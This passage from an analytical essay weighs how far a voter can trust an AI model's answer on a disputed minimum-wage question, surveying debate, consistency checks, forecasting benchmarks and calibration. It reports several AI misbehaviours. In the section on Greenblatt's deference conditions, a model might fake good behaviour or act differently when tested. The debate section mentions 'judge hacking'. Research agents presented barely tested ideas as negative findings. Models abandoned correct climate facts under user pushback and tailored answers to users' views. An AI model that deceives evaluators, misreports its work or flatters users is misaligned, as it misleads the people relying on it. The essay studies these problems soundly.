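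Shulman says that researchers can test, at least partly, whether good reasoning carries over to contested questions by using questions that once looked hopelessly speculative but now have answers. He also says that many disputes that seem to be about values rest partly on factual claims. Opponents of letting women into various professions, for instance, claimed that women did not want to enter them. Better reasoning can correct such claims even if it doesn't change people's values.

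Bentham's Bulldog notes that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, not for getting philosophy right. He thinks people have still learned some philosophical truths, because a general ability to reason was enough. He adds that if a system has the best methods in every field people can check and still can't be trusted in other fields, it is hard to see what could ever give people confidence in one.

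That last argument is weaker than it seems. There may be no better method of choosing a system, but the weight its answers deserve depends on how often it is right, and even the best available system could be little better than chance. The historical argument also assumes that people have found philosophical truths, which some philosophers would dispute.

The objection reduces the weight the voter should give the answer but doesn't eliminate it, because she can treat her doubts like any other uncertainty about reliability. Suppose a system answers 80% of checkable questions correctly. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this accuracy carries over fully to questions like hers, and a 40% chance that the system does no better there than a coin toss. She should then expect it to be right 68% of the time, so a "yes" would raise her confidence from 50% to 68%, compared with 80% if she were sure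 the accuracy carried over. If she thought there was only a 20% chance that it did, a "yes" would raise her confidence to 56%.

She can also look for a test that is closer to her question. She wants to know what the wage rise would cause, and forecasting next year's employment is not a very close test of that. Alexander notes that the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause can be large. Suppose a party would nominate a certain candidate only during an economic crisis, when its rivals would be unpopular anyway. A forecaster could correctly say that this candidate would probably win if nominated, even though another candidate would have done better in the same circumstances. Similarly, governments may tend to raise minimum wages when the economy is strong, so a model could predict employment after a rise very well and still be wrong about the rise's effect. A better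 test would use questions about cause and effect that were later settled by randomised experiments the model had not seen. If a system often guessed the results correctly from the earlier evidence, its record would be much more relevant to the voter's question.

### Greenblatt's conditions for relying on an AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asks for much more than a good test score. He considers whether people should hand AI systems nearly all the work of making later systems safe, including the strategic decisions. No one could properly check most of that work, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

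Greenblatt first requires that the system not secretly pursue aims of its own. It must also really try to do what people want on long, open-ended tasks, even when they can't tell good work from bad. Its judgement should be comparable to that of top human experts, including where feedback is poor or absent. And it must keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of human labour.

He admits that nobody really knows what level of judgement would be enough. The top experts in his field disagree strongly about what should happen, so matching them would not settle much by itself. He guesses that matching them would still be enough, partly because AI systems could pursue several strategies at once and gather new evidence. He also thinks people might combine systems that reason in different ways, similar to the mixture Bentham's Bulldog suggests.

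Greenblatt would test for these qualities by observing how a system behaves, but only after dealing with anything that could make the tests misleading. A system might fake good behaviour, or act differently because it recognised a test. Someone might have tampered with its training data, or might later feed it text that changes its behaviour. Once these have been ruled out, at least some of the tests must show that good behaviour extends to areas where no one can check it. Researchers can then try to improve the results, taking care not to train the system merely to pass.

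The voter has far less at stake, and she can give the model's answer a little weight without handing any decisions over to it. Greenblatt also accepts that people may rely on a system for some tasks before relying on it for all of them. But the order in which he addresses the problems also applies to her. She could learn little from even a perfect score on checkable questions if the model reasons differently when it detects that nobody can check its answer.

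### Graders slightly weaker than the system they grade

Shulman's plan tests reasoning by its results. Another approach is for people to judge the reasoning directly, which assumes that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work many people can recognise as excellent though few could have written it.

If this is generally true, people could build what he calls an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to produce systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers. Each generation of systems would then grade the next. Graders would judge the quality of an argument, not whether they agreed with its conclusion, unless the conclusion was so clearly wrong that the reasoning must have been badly flawed. At each stage, people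 could train several systems separately and trust the results most where the systems agreed.

Bentham's Bulldog sees two ways this could fail. The best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, so grading only how well they reason would not lead to the truth. And at some level, a grader may no longer be able to recognise work better than its own. Mistakes could also add up. If each round had an independent 5% chance of rewarding something other than good reasoning, such as a persuasive style, ten rounds would all go well only about 60% of the time. Such mistakes are easy to imagine, because people in the persuasion experiments found inaccurate claims about as convincing as accurate ones.

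Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has suggested using later models as graders in a different way. Today's AI recommends a strategy, and people agree that whichever AI system they trust most in ten years will score the recommendation. Forecasting systems then predict that score. For the voter, the question would become "What will the most trusted model of 2036 conclude about whether this wage rise eliminated jobs?" Unlike her original question, this one will have an answer she can look up.

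The 2036 model would have ten more years of research to draw on and could be less subject to some current pressures. But the forecasters would be predicting its verdict, not the truth, so if it had inherited a bias from the same body of text, a forecaster would score well by predicting that bias.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The ladder works only if a weaker judge can recognise a better answer. Researchers can test this on questions where they know the answer and the judge does not. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the dispute rather than work out the answer alone.

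In two papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up three of these studies, from 2023 and 2024, with human and AI judges. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

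Those results are dated, since the models involved are far behind current ones. The comparison also favours debate, because the source it was compared with was instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the voter's model was not. If a model is right 85% of the time without debate, a debate helps only if the judge is right more often than that. The studies show only that an opponent protects a judge against a source that is as likely to be wrong as right.

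*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) moved closer to public controversies than earlier work. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant. The researchers balanced true and false claims between the two conditions. The AI systems could cite evidence, but the judges could not look at the sources, much like the voter. The paper concludes that debate helped people judge the claims.

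The researchers repeated the experiment on 184 claims about the climate, using only AI judges. Of these, 146 were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have been right 79% of the time. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a judge can spot falsehoods, and the COVID-19 part is the better test. Even there, the claims were controversial among the public, but researchers could mark them true or false, so they were not contested in the way that the effects of a minimum wage are.

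Two papers from 2026 suggest that the benefit of debate depends on who is judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from using a weak judge's verdicts to reward a stronger model, as the ladder requires. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested whether debate could move judges towards the truth despite their prior beliefs, using ten scientific and technological discoveries that took expert knowledge to assess. People's judgements improved, and those who had been less confident gained more. Weaker AI models showed no comparable gain in most settings. Debate significantly improved their accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

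This result is somewhat encouraging for the voter, who starts at 50% and so resembles the people who gained most. It is less encouraging for the ladder, which replaces human graders with AI ones after the first step. Ten discoveries are a small sample, and better models may be better judges, but the fact that a person can grade a slightly better model doesn't show that a model can. The paper also warns of "judge hacking", in which an advanced system learns to exploit its judge's biases. Someone watching the debate couldn't tell whether a debater had won this way or by being right.

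Theorists have tried to design debates that a dishonest debater can't win. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, some have proved guarantees for protocols in which a computer program does the checking and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. This would help the voter only if the dispute came down to a few points that a person could judge correctly. Two debaters might narrow the minimum wage dispute to whether the regions in a particular study were similar enough to compare, but the voter may be no better able to judge that than the original question.

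### What consistency checks can and can't show

Debate experiments need questions with known answers, so their results, like other test results, have to transfer to contested questions. Consistency checks can be applied directly to a question nobody can settle, because they use the laws of probability to compare a model's answers with each other. This makes them attractive for evaluating systems that know more than their evaluators, a use Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023.

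Suppose the voter starts a new conversation and asks how likely it is that the wage rise would not cost jobs, and the model answers 45%. It had earlier put the chance of job losses at 70%, so it should have answered 30%. The two figures can't both be right because they add up to 115%.

She can also work out the minimum error. The two figures should add up to 100%, but their total is 15 points too high, so at least one of them must be wrong by 7.5 points or more, whatever the right probability is. Lowering each by 7.5 points gives the nearest coherent pair, 62.5% and 37.5%.

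That pair is also a better forecast whether or not the rise would eliminate jobs. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between each figure and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) and add up the results, so a lower score is better.

| | Score if the rise would cost jobs | Score if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Model's figures (70% and 45%) | 0.293 | 0.793 |
| Nearest coherent pair (62.5% and 37.5%) | 0.281 | 0.781 |

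The improvement is small, but the voter gets it without knowing anything about economics. If she had planned to adopt the model's 70%, she would do better to use about 62%.

Other checks compare the model's answers to related questions. The chance of losing at least 1,000 jobs can't be higher than the chance of losing any. The model's estimates for separate possibilities must also fit its overall estimate. Suppose the model's estimates are a 40% chance that her town's largest employer will close, a 90% chance of regional job losses if it does, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Together, these imply a 66% chance of job losses (0.4 × 90% plus 0.6 × 50%). If its overall estimate is 70%, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

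Passing every such check doesn't show that a model's answers are true. A model that puts the chance of job losses at 70% and of no job losses at 30% is consistent, but so is one that puts them at 20% and 80%, and they can't both be close to the right figure. The model that answered "50%" for every region would also pass the simplest check. A model could also accept a badly flawed study and work out all its consequences without contradiction. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same concern about reasoning in general, that it may make beliefs agree with each other without correcting a mistaken starting point.

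Passing a consistency test also becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it. A model can learn to give a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to 100% without learning anything about wages.

Failing a set of checks is stronger evidence about a model than passing them when most unreliable models would also pass. Suppose 90% of models that are reliable on questions like the voter's would pass, and 70% of unreliable models would too. If she first thought her model had a 50% chance of being reliable, a pass would raise that chance to only 56%, while a failure would lower it to 25%.

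## How reliable models are in different domains, and what that says about contested questions

Consistency checks can expose some bad answers, but only a record on questions with known answers shows how often a model is right. That record varies by domain, and so does the quality of the checking. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in a day. Checking a forecast may take months, and experts may never agree on whether a piece of research is good. The voter's question about wages is closer to the research case.

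### Mathematics

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tests models on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When it launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even a mathematical answer key needs checking.

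Open research problems have no answer key. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released, with claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Because of that selection, readers can't calculate a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

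Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For the others, readers have to rely on the written argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that about half of the results came out without full verification. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, since nobody can read hundreds of proofs in a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious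 ones.

Even specialists find the manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results, and its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". Two models from the same company had produced conflicting claims about a question with a definite answer, and neither claim was enough to settle it.

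The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of a larger claim, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of code. A day later, two organisations that maintain and use Lean certified it after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

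Someone who accepts this proof needs to trust the checking programs and the people who confirmed that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis, but not Claude. The proof shows that models can find correct answers to very hard questions, but it is little help in estimating how often their unchecked answers will be correct. The voter has no program that could check the model's paragraphs on labour demand.

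### Factual recall and expert questions

Tests of factual and professional knowledge use questions with an accepted answer. The best model in the Colombian law study mentioned earlier got 90.5% of them right. A single percentage like this leaves out how often a model admits that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two small models on short factual questions that models find difficult:

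| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The first model has slightly higher accuracy, but when the second gives an answer, it is nearly twice as likely to be right. Both models are now old, and current ones would score differently. OpenAI's explanation for the guessing still applies to any test that scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, because guessing can then only raise a model's score. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, answering would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

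Calibration on such questions can be very good, but further training can worsen it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy when it had only learned to predict text. The match was much worse after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Developers have changed their methods since, so this result is a reason to test the finished product's calibration, not to assume it is bad.

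### Forecasts against human forecasters

Forecasting is the closest researchers have come to testing models on contested questions, because informed people still disagree about the answer when the model makes its forecast. Some months later, everyone can see who was right.

A fair test of forecasting requires the model to make its forecast before the event. Several earlier claims that models matched the best humans came from tests on past events, whose outcomes the models may have seen in training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, gives this as a reason to doubt those claims and notes that a model cannot set aside what it already knows.

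ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. ForecastBench scores forecasts by the squared gap described earlier, called the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty and converts the result to an index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

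In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi AI's system came closest. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The superforecasters still had the highest overall score that month, 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, which builds forecasting models.

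Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasts, but the institute itself concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

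Metaculus collected more recent human forecasts from January to April 2026, when ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the questions it gave to bots. The bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus scored a team of leading bots against the Pros, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros were still more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots were more accurate, their margin was often larger. Metaculus also reports that nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

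On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on his bot, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and no question ran for more than about four months. The scoring also rewards being close to the truth for longest, which probably favours a bot that can follow every question all day.

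*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies that compete in forecasting tournaments. He compares tournament wins to exhibition results, but thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, mainly because they can do a week's research in half an hour. He adds that they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

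The voter is also using a chatbot, whereas the leading forecasting systems search widely, combine answers from several models and adjust the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind those systems.

### How much of the skill comes from market prices

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on each market question. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens means traders put the chance of that event at about 36%. A system could therefore score well by repeating the market's estimate. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

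Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculated what that price is worth. These are scores on the market questions alone, as of August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
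| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models did little better than guessing when they weren't shown the price, and when they were, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the price. After Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, none scored significantly above it, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, would each have done so if tested alone.

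The 51.5 figure is too pessimistic for the best systems, because ForecastBench runs its own models without access to news. But the comparison matters for contested questions, since nobody trades contracts on whether a wage rise would cause job losses. A system that forecasts well partly by finding a good estimate and adjusting it slightly would have no market price to start from. It might use a survey of economists instead, but the voter could read that survey herself.

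Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four leading models on all 104 matches of the tournament. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so asking a second model would rarely have changed the prediction.

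Bots' stated probabilities also need correction. Metaculus adjusted bots' forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, a method known as Platt scaling. This improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The adjustment would not have improved perfectly calibrated forecasts. For comparison, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.02, though on different questions. Among prize-winning bots, those that limited how extreme a forecast could be tended to do better, which suggests that bots' forecasts are sometimes too extreme. The voter can't correct her 70% this way, because she would need many past answers to similar questions and would need to know how those questions turned out.

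### Experiments, legal interpretation and research judgement

Because the voter's question is about causes, randomised experiments are a closer test than forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024). The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 in unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

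This is good evidence that even an older model contained some information about cause and effect. But those experiments measured how people answer survey questions after reading something, not how employers make decisions over two years. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave it at 0.85.

Predicting whether a published finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study is probably harder for a model, because its training data may repeat the original claim many times and the model has to judge whether that claim was sound. The minimum wage literature poses the same difficulty, since the training data includes the conclusions of many studies whose quality economists dispute.

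Legal tests such as the Colombian one mainly measure knowledge of points that already have an accepted answer. The question of whether delivery riders count as employees under an unclear new law has no accepted answer. Researchers could ask a model to predict the court's ruling and later score the prediction, but that would test how well it forecasts judges, who may themselves misread the law.

No later event shows whether research judgement was good, so experts have to grade it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents, which are models that can run programs and search the web on their own. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would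 a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was much weaker. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have believed that certain ideas had failed, when the agents had hardly tested them.

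The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. These models were better at noticing weak evidence than at producing strong evidence, so the voter might learn more by asking a model what is wrong with a study than by asking for its verdict on jobs.

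Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also come out since. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same faults. Anonymous reviewing would not obviously have been a better test. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

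The table lists these domains roughly in order of how soon and how surely people can check an answer.

| Domain | How people check | Latest result | Weight for an unchecked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer keys and computer-checked proofs | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. About 42% of OpenAI's main results have Lean proofs | High on problems like those in the tests, lower on a claimed new result |
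| Factual and expert questions | Accepted answers | Best model: 90.5% on Colombian law | High on settled points, especially from a model that sometimes declines to answer |
| Forecasts over a few months | The event | Leading systems about level with superforecasters; first AI win in a Metaculus Cup | Substantial for the best systems, less for a chatbot or where there is no market price |
| Results of experiments | Running the experiment | GPT-4: correlation of 0.85 in survey experiments (2024) | Some on the direction of an effect, less on its size |
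| Legal interpretation | A court's ruling, sometimes years later | Scores mostly cover settled law | Some as a prediction of the ruling, little on the correct reading |
| Research judgement | Expert opinion | Original authors rejected both AI papers | Little for the conclusion until someone has examined the evidence |

### Why an average overstates accuracy on contested questions

A model with high average accuracy can still do poorly on some kinds of questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a large set of yes-or-no questions. Four-fifths of them are easy, and it gets 97% of those right. The easy questions account for 77.6 of the 90 points (0.8 × 97), which leaves 12.4 points for the remaining fifth, so the model is right on only 62% of the hard questions. If the voter's question is one of the hard ones, a "yes" from the model should raise her confidence that the answer is yes from 50%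 to 62%, rather than to the 90% she would get from the average.

The result is very sensitive to the figures she starts from. Each row below has the same overall accuracy of 90%.

| Share of questions that are hard | Accuracy on the easy ones | Accuracy on the hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 70% |
| 20% | 97% | 62% |
| 20% | 99% | 54% |
| 30% | 97% | 74% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% |

In the first three rows, each two-point rise on the easy questions comes with an eight-point fall on the hard ones. The voter can't work out the figure she needs from an overall score unless she knows the mix of questions quite precisely, so testers should include plenty of hard questions and report the results on them separately. A test of 100 questions would contain only 20 hard ones, and a model with a true accuracy of 62% on those could easily get from 8 to 16 of them right.

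Good overall calibration can hide the same problem. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 90%, it would look perfectly calibrated, because 90% of its answers are right. But its confidence would be 7 points too low on the easy questions and 28 points too high on the hard ones.

ForecastBench has this kind of mix. According to Dominus, about half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 97% chance of happening, someone who says 97% can expect a Brier score of about 0.03, compared with 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance. Much of the average therefore comes from questions that traders consider nearly settled. But Dominus also found that the average entry did best relative to the price where the market was least certain. Prices contain less information there, so forecasters have more room to improve on them.

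A question can also be controversial without being hard for a model. Many of the conspiracy theories in the experiments described earlier had supporters, but the evidence against them was strong, and a model might do as well on them as on textbook questions. The calculation applies to questions on which informed people disagree because the evidence is mixed, as it seems to be with minimum wages.

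### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar questions?

Even a good score on hard questions would cover only particular kinds of question. An early study by Anthropic researchers, Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), trained models to estimate the chance that they would answer a question correctly. The skill partly carried over to new types of task. The models often gave higher estimates for questions they were more likely to get right, but the percentages were poorly calibrated. If that is still true, the voter could learn something when a model reports more confidence about one policy than another, even if she couldn't take its 70% literally.

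Newer evidence comes from forecasting. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely employment is to fall if the wage rise passes, than on ordinary ones, such as whether employment will fall. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

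If governments tend to raise minimum wages in good times, as suggested earlier, a correct conditional forecast can even point the wrong way about causes. Suppose these are the true chances that a region will lose jobs:

| State of the economy | With a wage rise | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 20% |
| Weak | 80% | 70% |

Suppose raising the minimum wage increases the chance that a region loses jobs by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30% in a strong economy and from 70% to 80% in a weak one. Suppose also that the economy is strong in 80% of the regions that raise the minimum wage but in only 40% of those that don't. Jobs would then fall in 40% of the regions that raise it and 50% of the others. A system that had learned these overall rates would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who read its forecasts as causal claims would wrongly conclude that raising the minimum wage protects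 jobs.

The remedy is to ask for a forecast in each row of the table. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this for far more combinations of circumstances than people could, and reports that at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would give the right answer only if the list of circumstances included every important one.

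Methods that work well in some subjects may fail in others. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and make small adjustments. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has led both human and AI forecasters to underestimate AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are seven famous math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a million-dollar prize each. One surprise is weak evidence against the method, since 5% events do happen. Several surprises could also come from a single mistake, because questions about AI progress tend to turn out the same way.

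The same is true of the minimum wage. If a model is wrong about how employers respond to higher labour costs, it will probably be wrong about many regions at once. Its record on other topics could still be excellent, so the voter would have no warning.

Long-range forecasts have been studied even less. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. The job losses the voter worries about might also take years to appear.

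The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure some of these differences with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play from that point many times to see what the decision caused. They can compare the accuracy of a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same game. The real world is harder to predict, but the drop in accuracy from one kind of forecast to the next might be similar.

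The test against randomised experiments proposed earlier would be most relevant to the voter if it used policy questions on which economists disagreed and both sides agreed beforehand to accept the result. The model would have to give its probabilities before the trial, without seeing a market price or a poll of experts. The testers would report its results on the most disputed questions separately and compare them with experts' answers.

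Such a test would also need about 270 independent questions to distinguish reliably between a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 62% of the time. That is nearly three times as many as in the latest Metaculus comparison with Pros. Questions about the same wage policy in 270 regions would not be independent, because one mistake about how employers behave could affect the model's answers to all of them.

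## Whether the stated view is the model's best judgement

Even a very large test scores only the answers a model gives to the testers. The voter asks her question in an ordinary conversation, where her wording and the rules the developer trained the model to follow can both change the answer. The 70% she gets may therefore differ from the figure that the model's information best supports.

A model's stated view can differ from its best judgement for several reasons. The answer may be unstable, changing with wording, language or chance. The model may be going along with the user, which is called sycophancy. Its developer may have trained it to hold back on political matters. Or the answer may serve the developer's interests while the explanation conceals this. Asking again will often expose an unstable answer, but it won't expose a consistent bias towards the developer.

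### Different answers to the same question

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of how well AI models handle climate science, covering up to 33 models and 13 languages. According to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. The Russian report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) adds that on nearly half of the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages. When two answers to a factual question conflict, at least one is wrong. Any given pair of languages probably conflicts less often, since one odd answer among 13 may be enough for a question to count.

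Small changes of wording within one language matter too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and let them reply only yes or no. He asked about each option separately, so a model that always preferred exactly one name would say yes half the time. These were the average rates:

| Question | Share of "yes" answers |
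|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with only Luna mentioned | 48% |
| The same question, with both names mentioned | 31% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% |

When the approval rate was 31%, the models must have endorsed neither name at least 38% of the time. That is a sensible reaction to a matter of taste, but a user who had asked only about Luna would have taken the "no" as advice against it. When the rate was 71%, the models must have approved both names at least 42% of the time. Similarly, the voter might get a different impression from asking whether the wage rise would cost jobs than from asking whether it was safe to go ahead.

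Sometimes a model changes its answer when the user has given no new information. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, while a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. Some of the changes after a counter-claim are therefore probably due to instability. If 10% of a model's answers change when a user only asks it to reconsider, and 25% change when the user disagrees, the disagreement accounts for only about 15 percentage points.

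*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites older research in which the same three words reversed 46% of answers. The tasks were different, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved. The paper also criticises SycEval, a widely used sycophancy test, for varying the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the answer.

### Models that give way

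*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, was released at COP31, the UN climate conference. In its best-known experiment, researchers asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions, including the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy did not change when simulated users introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics. When the users then disputed the models' answers and gave counterarguments for several rounds, all 15 models gave way more often, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points from around 90% on neutral questions, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*.

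Press accounts disagree about another figure from the study. Hindustan Times reports that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when a user mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK reports that eight in ten of the answers that became wrong did so at the first mild objection. The second version fits the other results better. If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 18%, but it fell only to between 55% and 59%. If the second version is right, the first objection accounts for about 26 of the percentage points lost, so the models gave up roughly three in ten of their correct answers as soon as the user said something like "I don't think that's right."

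Models may tailor their answers to the user. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* describes tests by the campaign group Global Witness in which Grok and ChatGPT answered differently depending on the user's apparent views. Grok offered climate-denial content to a user who appeared hostile to science. The voter should probably assume that anything she reveals about her politics can affect the answer.

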